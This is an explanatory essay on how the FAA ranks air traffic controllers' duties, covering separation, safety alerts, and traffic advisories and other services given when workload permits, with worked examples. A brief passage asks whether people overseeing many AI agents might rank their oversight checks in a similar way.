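# Duty priority and workload-permitting services in air traffic control, and what they suggest for the oversight of AI agents

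## How air traffic control works and why its duties are ranked

Air traffic controllers on the ground use radio to direct aircraft in flight and on the airport surface, chiefly to keep them from colliding. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) provides most of this service. When it announced a hiring plan in May, the FAA (2026) counted about 11,000 certified controllers at more than 300 facilities, against a full-staffing target of 12,563. *Chapter 2. General Control* of the FAA's handbook for controllers lists preventing collisions as the system's "primary purpose", alongside keeping traffic moving in good order. Controllers also pass on weather reports, warn of birds, point out nearby aircraft and help pilots whose equipment has failed. They can do all of this in light traffic but not in heavy traffic, so the FAA has written down which duties come first.

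### Sectors, positions and the shared frequency

The FAA divides the airspace into blocks called sectors, each with side boundaries, a floor and a ceiling, and makes one controller or a small team responsible for each. Controllers in an airport tower handle the runways and the few miles around them. Those in an approach control facility handle aircraft climbing away from or descending towards one or more airports, and those in an en route centre handle the long stretches between.

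Each control job in a facility is called a position. In a tower, the local controller clears aircraft to take off and land, the ground controller directs them along the taxiways, and the clearance delivery controller reads pilots their routes before departure. When traffic is light or staff are short, one person may work two or more of these jobs, which is called combining positions. According to IBTimes UK's *New FAA 'Line Up and Wait' Rule Hits Thanksgiving*, since 24 November 2026 the FAA has barred towers that let aircraft wait on the runway for take-off clearance from combining local control with ground control or clearance delivery.

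Each sector normally has one radio frequency, and every pilot in the sector talks and listens on it. Pilots overhear the instructions to other aircraft and can form some idea of the traffic. Only one person can speak at a time, and if two people transmit together, they block each other. Each instruction also takes up the frequency while the pilot reads it back and the controller listens for mistakes. As an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller gives the pilot the next sector's frequency, normally before the aircraft crosses the boundary. A controller who works combined sectors may have to listen to several frequencies, with pilots on one unable to hear the pilots on another.

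### Separation, flight rules and airspace classes

Separation means keeping aircraft at least a prescribed distance or height apart. CFI Notebook's *Separation Standards*, a study page for pilots, lists the basic methods as different altitudes, intervals of time or distance along a route, and different flight paths. Under radar, the usual minimum is three nautical miles near an airport and five en route, or 1,000 feet vertically. These minimums include a wide margin, so two aircraft that pass two and a half miles apart where the minimum is three have lost separation but were not about to collide. The FAA's *Visual Separation* (2026) defines a near mid-air collision as a gap of less than 500 feet.

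Aircraft may fly closer together than the radar minimum under visual separation, in which a pilot who sees the other aircraft, or a tower controller who sees both, keeps them apart.

The separation a controller must provide depends on the rules each pilot is flying under. Under instrument flight rules (IFR), the pilot follows a route and altitude that a controller has cleared, and can fly through cloud. Under visual flight rules (VFR), the pilot flies by looking outside, in weather clear enough to do so, and is responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. In much of the sky, a VFR pilot does not have to talk to a controller. Controllers separate IFR aircraft from one another throughout controlled airspace, but the separation they provide to VFR aircraft depends on the class of airspace, which the FAA designates by letter.

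| Airspace | Where it lies | What separation a VFR aircraft gets |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | From 18,000 feet up | None needed: all flights are normally IFR |
| Class B | Around the busiest airports | From IFR and VFR aircraft |
| Terminal Radar Service Area (TRSA) | Around certain other airports | From IFR and VFR aircraft, if the pilot takes part |
| Class C | Around mid-sized airports | From IFR aircraft only |
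| Classes D and E | Around smaller airports with towers (D); most other controlled airspace (E) | Since 28 October 2026, from IFR aircraft, under basic radar service |
| Class G | Uncontrolled airspace, mostly near the ground | None |

The entry for Classes D and E is new. The FAA acknowledged in *Separation* (2026) that it had no defined standard for separating VFR from IFR aircraft outside Class B, Class C and the TRSAs, and it supplied one. A controller there may now use visual separation, 500 feet of vertical separation, or "target resolution", which means that the two radar targets on the display do not touch. If the controller uses target resolution and the aircraft will pass within a mile and a half of each other, both must be on a course or heading the controller assigned, except in an airport's VFR traffic pattern. Two helicopters, at least one of them VFR, need no separation from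 each other; the controller gives their pilots advisories and alerts instead. Two VFR aeroplanes in Class E still get no separation, so their pilots depend on seeing each other and on whatever the controller has time to tell them.

### From traffic advisory to safety alert

Controllers work with three kinds of warning that are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how they differ. A turboprop on an IFR flight is heading north at 200 knots and has just begun descending from 6,000 feet to 3,000 at 1,000 feet a minute. A small Cessna, flying VFR, is heading west at 110 knots, level at 4,500 feet. They are six miles apart in Class E airspace, and both pilots are talking to the same approach controller. If nobody acts, the turboprop will pass less than 100 feet below the Cessna in about 95 seconds.

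The simplest remedy is for the controller to separate the aircraft by stopping the turboprop's descent at 5,000 feet, so that they pass with 500 feet between them.

Suppose the controller instead begins with a traffic advisory, which tells a pilot about a nearby aircraft so that the pilot can look for it. The FAA has controllers give the other aircraft's position on a clock face, its distance and its direction of flight, with its type and altitude if known. The turboprop's pilot therefore hears of traffic at one o'clock, six miles, westbound, a Cessna at 4,500 feet. The advisory doesn't order the pilot to turn or climb. If the pilot reports the Cessna in sight, the controller may give the pilot the task of staying clear of it by eye. Since 28 October 2026 the controller has kept part of that task, and must order a turn or a change of altitude on seeing that the two radar targets will merge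 with less than 500 feet of height between them. The FAA's wording for that order begins "Targets appear likely to merge".

Suppose that the pilot does not see the Cessna and the controller has turned to other traffic. With perhaps forty seconds left, the radar computer, which projects each aircraft's track forward, issues a conflict alert, an automatic warning that two aircraft are getting too close. Their labels flash on the controller's screen and a tone sounds. The pilots do not see or hear the alert. It can also go off when the aircraft are in no danger, for instance when one pilot already has the other aircraft in sight, so the controller has to look and decide whether the danger is real.

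A safety alert is a controller's urgent warning that an aircraft is unsafely close to terrain, an obstacle or another aircraft. The controller must give the alert as soon as they become aware of the situation. In this case, the controller tells the turboprop's pilot where the Cessna is and advises a climb, ending with the word "immediately", as the FAA requires whenever a controller suggests a maneuver in an alert. The warning reaches the pilot only if the controller notices the flashing label, judges the danger and speaks. Airliners and many other large aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, that warns their pilots directly, but a small Cessna usually does not.

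### The FAA order and the ICAO documents

FAA Order JO 7110.65, *Air Traffic Control*, contains the procedures and radio wording that American controllers use. The FAA's *Chapter 1. General* lists its audience as everyone in the Air Traffic Organization, the branch of the FAA that runs the service, and anyone else who uses the organization's directives. Military controllers also use the order, with some procedures of their own. It does not govern pilots, who answer to federal regulations. Controllers must know the parts that concern their work and use their best judgment in situations the order does not cover. Two facilities may agree on extra procedures, but they may not normally reduce the order's separation minima.

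The FAA letters each edition and amends it through numbered changes. Edition BB replaced AA on 20 February 2025, and its Change 3 is dated 9 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). JO 7110.65BB with Change 3 is therefore in force until 24 December 2026, when edition CC is due to replace it. The amendments in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes*, as posted in September, cover matters such as the briefing when one controller relieves another and the call signs of foreign aircraft. They do not change the paragraphs on duty priority, safety alerts and traffic advisories.

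Between these dates the FAA amends the order by notice, and several of its 2026 notices bear on collisions. The FAA's *Traffic Advisories* (2026), in force since 19 May, directs controllers in Class D airspace to issue advisories to certain aircraft approaching parallel runways 1,000 feet or less apart. The FAA's *Helicopter Separation Procedures* (2026) bans controllers from using visual separation for a helicopter crossing the path of arriving or departing aircraft in Class B, Class C or TRSA. The ban began as an interim measure in March and becomes permanent on 24 December. AVweb's *FAA Makes Helicopter Separation Ban Permanent* describes a companion notice, effective the same day, that deletes a remark from the traffic advisory paragraph saying no separation minima apply to VFR aircraft outside those areas. The October rule on separating VFR from IFR aircraft had made that remark out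 of date.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes two relevant documents that sit above the national rules. Annex 11 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, *Air Traffic Services*, defines what air traffic services are for and contains standards and recommended practices. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2016), known as PANS-ATM or Doc 4444, gives the working procedures in more detail. It grew out of procedures that a conference on North Atlantic routes drew up in Dublin in 1946. It is now in its sixteenth edition, with a twelfth amendment that became applicable in November 2024.

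ICAO's annex standards carry more legal weight than PANS-ATM. ICAO's Council adopts the standards under Article 37 of the Convention, and a state that does not follow one must notify ICAO of the difference under Article 38. The Council approves PANS-ATM and recommends it to states. Article 38 does not cover differences from PANS-ATM, although ICAO draws states' attention to a provision for publishing significant ones in their own aeronautical information. Both texts apply to controllers only when a state puts them into effect. American controllers therefore work from JO 7110.65, and follow ICAO's documents where the United States controls airspace beyond its own territory and those documents require something different.

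ICAO notes in its foreword to PANS-ATM that the aims of the control service under Annex 11 do not include preventing collisions with terrain, which remains the pilot's responsibility. The FAA, by contrast, treats a terrain warning as a safety alert and ranks it among a controller's first-priority duties.

### Why a controller must leave work undone

A controller can say only one thing at a time, usually on one frequency. Suppose that a sector has fifteen aircraft and that each needs a ten-second exchange, including instruction and readback, every two minutes. That makes 150 seconds of talk for every 120 seconds available, not counting time to call a neighbouring sector, type into the computer or look at the screen. Real traffic is less regular, but the limit still applies, and the FAA lists frequency congestion among the factors that may prevent a controller from providing a service.

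Controllers with too much work have difficulty postponing any of it, because aircraft cannot stop. At 200 knots the turboprop covers more than three miles a minute, and putting it into a holding pattern would take further instructions on the same crowded frequency. Supervisors can divide a busy sector between two controllers, and other staff can keep more aircraft from entering it, but these steps take time and do not remove the aircraft already inside. Much of the work is also useful only briefly. The turboprop's pilot needed to hear about the Cessna within a particular minute and a half, and an advisory two minutes late would have been useless. A controller who falls behind therefore cannot make up all the missed work later.

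Load shedding is leaving out less important work under heavy load so that the most important work still gets done. The term comes from electricity supply, where an operator who cannot meet demand cuts off some customers to keep the whole grid from failing. Controllers who run out of time will shed load with or without a rule, but a rule affects which work they leave out. Without one, they are apt to do the work that draws the most attention. A pilot who wants a different altitude will call repeatedly, while two aircraft can converge without either pilot calling. With a ranking settled beforehand by people who had time to think, the controller knows to look at the converging pair first. The drawback is that an advisory the controller leaves out may be the one that would have let a pilot see another aircraft in time.

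People who supervise AI systems can run short of attention in a similar way. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, such as running code or sending messages, and one person may have many agents working at once. An oversight check is a person or a monitoring program examining what an agent plans, does or has done, for example by approving a file deletion beforehand or reviewing the agent's records afterwards. Several kinds of check are already in use, and people already let some of them lapse. Someone can usually pause an agent, which nobody can do to an aircraft in flight, but pausing every agent until its turn came would remove much of the reason for using them. Should a person supervising many agents have a written ranking like the controller's, with some checks that must always happen and others that may lapse when time is short?

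## The US ranking: separation and safety alerts come first

The FAA ranks a controller's duties in the four short clauses of paragraph 2-1-2, "Duty Priority", in *General Control*. In the first clause, it directs controllers to give "first priority" to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts, and to use good judgment in ordering everything else. The other clauses cover support for national security, weather information, and additional services, the FAA's name for help such as traffic advisories.

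### A protected top tier

Controllers must separate aircraft "as required in this order", so the extent of the duty depends on the airspace and the flight rules. They do not have to separate two VFR aeroplanes in Class E airspace, and their only first-priority duty towards those aircraft is to issue safety alerts.

The security clause directs controllers to support national security and homeland defense, for instance by reporting suspicious aircraft or pilots. Under the weather clause, controllers give pilots weather information and ask them to report conditions, since a pilot in cloud may be the only person who knows there is ice in it. The FAA attaches no workload condition to either clause, but controllers provide additional services "to the extent possible", subject to higher-priority duties, radar limitations, traffic volume, frequency congestion and workload.

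The four clauses give only a partial ranking. The FAA uses "first priority" only in the opening clause and never calls security second or weather third. It puts additional services below "higher priority duties", so they rank near the bottom, but it leaves the order of most other work to the controller. In a note to the paragraph in *General Control*, the FAA explains that so many variables are involved that a standard list to fit every situation is "virtually impossible". The controller must weigh each situation and do first whatever is "most critical from a safety standpoint". The FAA's *Flight Services* (2014), the order for the specialists who brief pilots, has a similar statement.

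Suppose a controller has two calls to make, one to report an aircraft that has strayed from its route and is behaving oddly, and one to tell a climbing pilot that an earlier flight met severe icing just above. If the order of the clauses set the priority, the security report would go first. Under the note, the controller warns the pilot first if the ice is a minute away, and may make the security report first if the ice is fifty miles away.

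The FAA does not let workload override the top-tier duties, but it makes an exception for emergencies. Under paragraph 2-1-1, a controller may depart from the order's procedures and minima, including separation minima, when necessary to help an aircraft that has declared an emergency.

### When a controller must give a safety alert

Under paragraph 2-1-6, the controller must issue a safety alert "if you are aware" that an aircraft's position or altitude puts it, in the controller's judgment, unsafely close to terrain, an obstruction or another aircraft. Unlike separation, a safety alert has no set distance. The controller may learn of the danger from a conflict alert, an altitude shown on the display, an automatic low-altitude warning or a pilot's report.

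The duty to alert depends on danger, so it does not follow the separation rules. A controller may reasonably decide that two airliners slightly closer than the required separation need no alert, while two VFR aircraft may need one urgently even though the controller owes them no separation.

The duty extends to aircraft under another controller. The FAA warns controllers not to assume that the responsible controller has seen the danger and issued the alert, and requires them to inform that controller. This guards against the common failure where two people see the same problem and each assumes the other is handling it. The controller who notices the danger usually cannot warn the pilot directly, because the pilot is on another frequency.

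In the FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an alert about terrain begins with the words "low altitude alert". The controller then tells the pilot to check the aircraft's altitude immediately and, unless the aircraft is already on final approach, gives the minimum altitude for the area. An alert about another aircraft begins with "traffic alert" and gives that aircraft's position. If feasible, the controller also offers a course of action, such as a left turn or a climb, and ends with the word "immediately".

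The FAA allows controllers to say "immediately" only when a pilot must act quickly to avoid an imminent situation, and "expedite" only when prompt action will keep an imminent situation from developing. If controllers used "immediately" to speed up ordinary climbs, pilots would have less reason to act quickly when they heard it in an alert.

A safety alert is still advice. The FAA's model wording is "advise you turn left immediately", and once the controller has issued the alert, the pilot alone decides what to do. The pilot may already have the other aircraft in sight, or may see that a left turn leads into cloud. The controller may stop issuing alerts when the pilot reports taking action to resolve the situation. Acknowledging the call is not reporting action, so on a strict reading the controller should keep issuing alerts.

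### What workload excuses

All of these requirements depend on awareness, and a busy controller notices less. The first note to paragraph 2-1-6 of the FAA's order, *Safety Alert*, makes the alert a first priority once the controller "observes and recognizes" the danger. Workload, traffic volume, the limits of the radar and the time available all affect whether the controller could reasonably have noticed the danger, but the FAA does not list them as reasons for staying silent after noticing it. The FAA also requires controllers to remain vigilant, so they cannot avoid the duty by not looking.

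Suppose two controllers each have fifteen aircraft. One is reading a long clearance to a pilot at the edge of the sector and, for twenty seconds, does not see two aircraft converging on the other side. The other sees the converging pair, concludes that they are dangerously close, and finishes the clearance before alerting the pilots. Workload may excuse the first delay but not the second, even if the second is shorter.

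The FAA has drawn this line for about half a century. The 1975 controllers' manual stated that the alert paragraph "does not impose a duty to see the development of such situations", but required controllers to tell the pilot about any they did observe. Angle of Attack's *Safety Alert*, a flight school's annotated copy of the FAA's manual for pilots, similarly cautions that issuing an alert "cannot be mandated", but that pilots can expect one on a "reasonable, though intermittent basis".

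This line is hard to apply after an accident. Investigators cannot observe when a controller recognized a danger, so they must infer it from recordings and from what the controller did next and remembers. A controller can also see an aircraft without judging it unsafe. Judge Becker, dissenting in *Redhead v. United States*, an appeal over a crash in mountainous country, described a controller whose screen showed the plane's altitude as it descended and who knew that nearby peaks reached 2,900 feet. When he asked the pilot's intentions, the pilot answered that he was getting "some ground contact" and thought he would make it. The plane then flew at 2,600 to 2,700 feet for three minutes and struck a ridge. The controller had issued no alert because he assumed that a pilot who descended must be in weather clear enough to see the ground.

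The majority held that the controller was entitled to assume this and did not owe an alert. Becker thought he should have realized the assumption was wrong from the poor weather at nearby stations and a helicopter pilot's report of flying in cloud close by. They disagreed about what a reasonable controller would have concluded from the facts on the screen, and the FAA's note does not settle that. The note requires controllers to warn of a danger they have recognized, but a controller who sees all the facts and wrongly concludes that the pilot is safe has not recognized one.

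In WTOP's *How long will it take to make DC skies safer?* (2026), John Nance, an aviation analyst and former Air Force pilot, makes a broader complaint about the order. Discussing the January 2025 collision near Washington, in which the controller gave no safety alert, he calls the order an attempt to demand perfect performance from people who can never deliver it. That overstates what paragraph 2-1-6 demands, since the FAA accepts there that controllers will miss some dangers. His complaint is more accurate about separation, because the FAA makes no comparable allowance in paragraph 2-1-2.

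### When both duties fall due at once

The FAA gives separation and safety alerts equal priority. With a single pair of aircraft, the two duties seldom conflict. A controller who turns one aircraft early enough won't need to issue an alert, and a late alert that suggests a turn may restore some separation.

More often, a controller delays the alert to be sure of the situation first. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, examined a collision between a Sabreliner business jet and a small Cessna. The controller had given the Sabreliner a turn that conflicted with other traffic. When he saw that the aircraft were too close, he called each Cessna pilot separately to verify call signs and positions. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB found that his priority should have been to separate the aircraft by issuing a safety alert to the Sabreliner's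 crew. He had some reason to check, since a warning based on the wrong aircraft could send a pilot the wrong way. But the calls took seconds in which the crew could have acted, and paragraph 2-1-6 requires only that the controller believe the aircraft are in unsafe proximity.

The two duties compete when they concern different aircraft. Suppose the turboprop and the Cessna from the earlier example will pass within 100 feet of each other in 25 seconds. Elsewhere in the sector, two airliners will drop below their three-mile minimum, also in 25 seconds, but would still miss each other by two and a half miles. Each call takes eight seconds. If the controller warns the turboprop first, its pilot has 17 seconds to climb, but the airliners' pilots get their instruction with nine seconds left, probably too late to keep three miles apart. If the controller calls the airliners first, they may keep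 their three miles, but the turboprop's pilot has only nine seconds to climb.

If the controller warns the turboprop first, the airliners will probably breach the separation minimum, but calling the airliners first risks a collision. Both tasks are first priority, so the controller has to follow the note to paragraph 2-1-2 and do whatever is most critical for safety, which here means warning the turboprop. The note helps less when two pairs of aircraft are equally close to colliding, because the controller then has to choose between them and the FAA's only guidance is to use "best judgment".

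### Which aircraft goes first

Pilots waiting to take off may be more familiar with a different ranking, that of aircraft. Under paragraph 2-1-4, the FAA's *Operational Priority*, controllers serve aircraft on a "first come, first served" basis as circumstances permit, with a list of exceptions that now has sixteen entries. This ranking determines who gets a runway, altitude or direct route when several pilots want it, while the ranking of duties determines which task a controller does next.

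An aircraft in distress has the right of way over all others. Civil air ambulance flights get priority handling when the pilot says "MEDEVAC" with the call sign on the radio; an entry in the flight plan is not enough. Controllers also give priority to the President's aircraft, search and rescue flights, fighters on their way to identify an unknown aircraft, and weather reconnaissance flights. They give priority only "if able" to diverted flights and to "FALLEN HERO" flights, which carry the remains of service members and which the FAA added to the priority list in 2018. An IFR flight plan gives a pilot no priority over VFR aircraft, so an airliner may have to take its turn behind a training aircraft already in the landing pattern.

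The FAA's *Briefing Guide* (2017) states that, apart from distress, the entries are not ranked against each other. If an air ambulance and a rescue flight want the same runway at the same moment, the controller decides which goes first. The 2014 edition had one exception, an entry specifying which flights came ahead of observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty. That entry is no longer on the list.

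A tower controller writes in Flying's *first come first served* of hearing nearly every day from pilots who think someone has jumped the queue. The controller's reasons for changing the order go beyond the official exceptions to include route, weather, traffic flow and controller workload.

The two rankings can apply within the same minute. Suppose an air ambulance pilot asks for a direct route while two other aircraft are converging. The controller deals with the converging pair first, because separation is a first-priority duty and the FAA grants priority handling only "without compromising safety". The ambulance then gets its route ahead of an airliner that asked earlier.

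### How the wording changed

The FAA added terrain warnings to the top tier in June 1975. In the announcement, which Becker quotes, the FAA cited "recent controlled flights into the ground", meaning crashes of aircraft that were still under their pilots' control. It presented the alert as a way to help pilots carry out their own responsibilities, so pilots kept the duty to avoid the ground. The first-priority alert that Becker quotes from the 1975 manual covered terrain and obstructions. By 2014 the FAA's clause covered safety alerts in general, including warnings about other aircraft.

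The FAA has also changed the statement of purpose in paragraph 2-1-1. In August 2013 it added a phrase about providing a "safe, orderly, and expeditious" flow of traffic, on the recommendation of a steering committee that drew on controllers' core values. The FAA (2014) left the phrase out of the April 2014 edition by mistake and issued a notice in March, before the edition took effect, to restore it. The restored paragraph listed preventing collisions, keeping traffic flowing and supporting national security in one sentence as the system's "primary purpose", so a reader could take them as equally important. The current text gives that title to preventing collisions alone and lists the other aims as additional. It also refers to a collision "involving aircraft" instead of "between aircraft", so it can cover an aircraft that hits a vehicle on the runway.

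Paragraph 2-1-2 did not mention weather until the FAA amended it on 27 April 2017. The FAA's air traffic branch keeps a list, called the Top 5, of the hazards that contribute most to risk in the system. One item for 2015 was the handling of weather information, including the need to ask pilots for reports of significant conditions and pass them on. In 2016 the committee that revises the handbook proposed making this an explicit duty priority, and the FAA placed the new clause ahead of the one on additional services. The weather duty has no workload condition of its own, but it ranks below the top tier, so a controller with converging aircraft must still deal with them first.

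In the same amendment, the FAA revised the list of priority aircraft, replacing phrases such as "special handling" and "expeditious handling" with "priority handling". It also moved a caution about heavy traffic from the air ambulance entry to the head of the paragraph, where it applies to every flight on the list.

The FAA can also make a duty stricter without raising its priority, as it did in its May 2026 notice on parallel runways. Before the notice, the FAA had no specific requirement for traffic advisories in those cases, and controllers judged whether the aircraft were close enough to warrant one. The FAA made the change after what it called recent safety events, and it did not change the wording of paragraph 2-1-2.

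## What "workload permitting" requires of a controller

In paragraph 2-1-1 of its order, the FAA describes additional services as "not optional" but "required when the work situation permits", although the phrase "workload permitting", which pilots often hear, can make them sound like a favor. A controller with a new report of geese near the runway must pass it on if there is time, but may leave it out while turning two converging aircraft away from each other.

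In the 2014 edition, the FAA described these services as something the system "has the capability to provide, with certain limitations". It now writes that the system "must provide" them to the extent permitted.

### Six reasons for leaving a service out

In the same paragraph, the FAA lists six factors that may prevent a controller from providing a service: the volume of traffic, frequency congestion, the quality of surveillance, the controller's workload, higher-priority duties, and "the physical inability to scan and detect" the situations that call for the service.

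Several of these usually come together, since a sector full of aircraft tends to have a busy frequency and a busy controller, but one can be enough to prevent a service. A controller with four aircraft and nothing else to do still can't call out traffic while a pilot is reading back a long clearance. Poor surveillance can also rule out an advisory in light traffic, because radar may not show a small aircraft at all, or may show its position without its altitude. The FAA's *Chapter 5. Radar* allows controllers to provide radar services only if they are personally satisfied that the display and equipment are adequate.

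Workload justifies omitting an additional service more readily than omitting a safety alert. The controller may notice a situation, know that the pilot would benefit from hearing about it, and still say nothing because the controller needs the time for a higher-priority duty.

The FAA introduces the six factors with "including, but not limited to", so others may count. Its Pilot/Controller Glossary, which defines the terms that pilots and controllers share, is more restrictive and makes additional services "contingent only upon" the controller's ability to fit them in among higher duties and the same factors that paragraph 2-1-2 names. Under either version, a controller who has time cannot decline a service just because they don't want to provide it.

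### What counts as an additional service

The FAA defines additional services in the glossary as advisory information from air traffic control, and gives eight examples:

- traffic advisories;
- vectors, meaning headings to fly, for a pilot who has received a traffic advisory and asks for help in avoiding the other aircraft;
- telling a pilot whose aircraft is 300 feet or more from its assigned altitude, according to a readout that the controller has verified;
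- telling a pilot that traffic is no longer a factor;
- information about weather and about chaff, the reflective strips that military aircraft release to confuse radar;
- weather assistance;
- information about birds;
- watching the airspace around a holding pattern on radar.

These are only examples, so other kinds of help can qualify. Safety alerts are not among them, since they belong to the top tier.

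Weather is harder to classify because paragraph 2-1-2 gives it its own clause, while the glossary lists it among the services that workload can displace. A controller who had no time to pass on a weather report could cite the glossary, and a critic could cite the order. The controller has the better case if they had to separate aircraft or issue a safety alert at the time.

The order also covers several of the eight services in separate paragraphs, which the FAA wrote as plain instructions. Controllers must issue information about birds for at least 15 minutes after a report, unless they learn sooner that the birds have gone. They must watch a holding area shown on their display whenever aircraft are holding there, and try to detect any that stray. Neither paragraph includes a workload condition. A controller would have to learn of that condition from the general paragraphs, 2-1-1 and 2-1-2,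 and the glossary.

### Who decides, and what the pilot hears

The FAA's glossary gives the controller "complete discretion" to decide whether they can provide or continue a service in a particular case. The pilot may not question the reason for a refusal, and the controller need not give one. *Chapter 4. Air Traffic Control*, in the FAA's Aeronautical Information Manual for pilots, includes both points in its description of the radar traffic information service. The wording is current in both publications, which the FAA last amended on 9 July 2026.

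A service can be both mandatory and at the controller's discretion because the discretion covers only whether the controller is able to provide it. A controller who is able to provide it must do so.

Suppose three controllers each say nothing to two VFR pilots on converging paths. The first has fourteen aircraft and is talking without a break, so she doesn't have to give the advisory. The second has three aircraft and knows he has time. He has broken the rule, because he has no discretion to refuse a service he knows he can give. The third is newly qualified and also has three aircraft, but she feels overwhelmed and honestly believes she cannot manage another call.

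The FAA's texts set different tests for whether the new controller owed the service. The manual for pilots makes it "entirely dependent upon whether controllers believe they are in a position to provide it", so her belief is enough. Under paragraph 2-1-1 of the controllers' order, the service is due when the work situation permits, and with three aircraft it probably did. The order is the better guide to her duty because it binds controllers, while the manual tells pilots what to expect. But nobody else can feel her workload, and a supervisor looking at the same screen might see only three aircraft.

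The FAA's glossary bars questions "by the pilot" about a controller's reason for not providing a service. This makes sense on a crowded frequency, where arguing about why there was no time for one advisory would use up time for the next. The rule does not bar a supervisor or an investigator from asking afterwards.

The pilots hear the same silence from all three controllers. The FAA doesn't require controllers to give a reason, and these paragraphs contain no general rule that they must tell a pilot when they have stopped giving advisories. A pilot who has heard nothing for five minutes can't tell whether there is no traffic to report or the controller is busy. British controllers, by contrast, must tell the pilot when they cannot keep up the service. The FAA instead cautions pilots in its glossary that "there are many times" when a controller cannot give traffic advisories, and that pilots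 must keep looking out of the window in any case.

In some situations, American controllers do have to tell pilots that a service is unavailable. If a pilot asks for a vector around traffic and the controller can't provide it, the controller must say so. The FAA also promises VFR pilots in terminal areas that, if the radar fails, controllers will tell them when services are limited or unavailable. Under paragraph 2-1-26 of the FAA's order, controllers must also make sure that their supervisor knows of a potential sector overload. A controller who is too busy for advisories may therefore have to tell the supervisor but not the pilots who are missing the service.

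### Are traffic advisories optional?

The glossary lists traffic advisories first among its examples of additional services, but in paragraph 2-1-21 the FAA also tells controllers to issue them. Outside Class A airspace, and unless the pilot has asked not to get them, controllers must issue advisories to every IFR or VFR aircraft on their frequency when they judge that it may come closer to another aircraft than the separation minimum. Where no minimum applies, they must do so when they judge that the proximity "warrants it". In May 2026 the FAA added specific cases on close parallel runways.

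The paragraph is probably not absolute, even though it has no workload condition. The paragraphs on birds and holding patterns have none either, and the FAA classes all of these as additional services. In its glossary entry on traffic advisories, the FAA also states that controllers provide them "to the extent possible", subject to the limits that apply to additional services generally. Under these texts, the controller has to decide whether the aircraft are close enough to justify an advisory and whether there is time to give it.

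Those decisions can both lead a controller to say nothing, but for different reasons. A controller who judges that a Cessna will pass safely behind another aircraft owes no advisory. A controller who thinks the two will pass uncomfortably close does owe one, but is excused while busy separating airliners. Once the controller has time, the duty returns if the advisory would still be useful, and the controller should give it even though it will be late.

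The turboprop and the Cessna from the earlier example show how the first decision works. Paragraph 2-1-21 lists VFR aircraft outside Class B, Class C and the TRSAs as a case where no separation minimum applies. The Cessna is flying VFR in Class E, so the controller has to judge whether the two aircraft are close enough to warrant a call. They clearly are if the turboprop keeps descending, because it will pass less than 100 feet below the Cessna.

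An advisory can take several calls. If the pilot doesn't report the other aircraft in sight, the controller must later tell the pilot when that aircraft is no factor or has disappeared from the radar display. The pilot may also ask for a vector around it. A controller deciding whether there is time for an advisory has to consider the follow-up as well as the first ten or twelve seconds.

The FAA tells pilots that IFR aircraft outside Class A airspace routinely receive traffic information, while VFR aircraft "may" receive it when their pilots ask. Paragraph 2-1-21 doesn't make this distinction. Its instruction to controllers covers both kinds of flight, so it is more generous to a VFR pilot who is already on the frequency. A pilot who has never called doesn't get this protection, because the controller can't advise someone who isn't listening.

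The FAA requires the advisory in a few settings. Under Angle of Attack's copy of the manual, controllers must issue advisories to each aircraft on converging runways where the projected flight paths cross. 123ATC's *Target Resolution*, a copy of the FAA glossary that 123ATC no longer updates, has a note that makes advisories and safety alerts mandatory when a controller separates aircraft only by keeping their radar targets from touching. With so little space between the aircraft, it is reasonable for the pilots to look for each other, so the advisory helps keep them apart. A controller too busy to give it should probably choose a method that leaves more room.

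### When two radar targets are about to merge

The FAA has a separate paragraph, 5-1-4, for aircraft whose radar targets appear likely to merge. It applies to aircraft on radar at 10,000 feet or above, to jets at any altitude and to the President's aircraft, except while they are in a holding pattern. The controller must tell their pilots about the other traffic unless the aircraft are more than the minimum vertical distance apart. Where that minimum is 1,000 feet, the controller must therefore alert two airliners passing exactly 1,000 feet apart vertically, even though they are properly separated.

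The general instruction on advisories, 2-1-21, stops at 18,000 feet, the floor of Class A airspace, while the merging-target procedure in 5-1-4 also applies above that altitude. 5-1-4 does not cover the turboprop or the Cessna, because both are propeller aircraft below 10,000 feet. If the turboprop were a business jet, its pilot would be entitled to traffic information under 5-1-4, but the Cessna's pilot would still depend on 2-1-21.

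The merging-target procedure also leaves less to judgment. The controller decides only whether the targets look likely to merge, not whether their proximity warrants a call. If the pilot asks for a vector to avoid the traffic, the controller must provide it or tell the pilot that it isn't possible. If a pilot between 29,000 and 41,000 feet reports that they can't hold altitude accurately enough for 1,000-foot separation because of turbulence, the controller must go beyond informing the pilot and turn the aircraft to keep the targets apart.

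Workload probably excuses some missed merging-target calls. The FAA does not mention workload in paragraph 5-1-4, but the call is still a traffic advisory in the ordinary sense, so the glossary's conditions probably apply to it. Paragraph 2-1-2 also ranks it below separation and safety alerts. In light traffic, a controller would have trouble defending the omission, since merging targets are easy to see on the screen.

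### Direct routes and other requests

In paragraph 2-1-18, the FAA requires controllers to respond to requests from pilots, vehicle operators and other controllers, but not to approve them. A controller may approve a request, approve it with restrictions, reply "unable" and give a reason if time permits, or reply "stand by". The FAA sets no time limit for the reply, or for a further answer after "stand by".

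A controller who can't provide traffic advisories to a pilot who asks for them should therefore reply "unable" or "stand by". If the controller has been giving advisories routinely, the pilot may not be told when they stop, because there was no request to answer.

Pilots often request direct routes, since flying straight to a distant point saves time and fuel. The FAA's note in *4-4-1. Route Use* describes a direct course that the controller offers or the pilot requests during flight, from the aircraft's present position to a navigation aid, a waypoint or an airport. Workload matters here too, but the duty is weaker than for additional services. A controller with time to spare must give a traffic advisory that is due, but may refuse a direct route. In its glossary entry on the routes that its computers apply automatically, the FAA writes that controllers "may" assign a requested route when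 workload or traffic permits.

Handling the request can also take more work than the radio exchange. Before changing an aircraft's route, the controller must make sure the change is coordinated with every controller whose airspace it affects, unless the facilities have agreed otherwise. A ten-second approval may need a phone call first, and the controller has to check that the new course does not cross other traffic.

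Safety can give a request more weight, so a controller should not treat a request to turn away from a thunderstorm like a request to fly straight to the destination, even though the two may sound alike on the radio. In its glossary, the FAA advises controllers to honor a pilot's request for a different clearance, as far as is practical and safe, when the pilot has information that makes another course more practicable or when the aircraft's equipment or company procedures rule out the original. If a clearance would put the aircraft in jeopardy, the pilot is responsible for asking for another.

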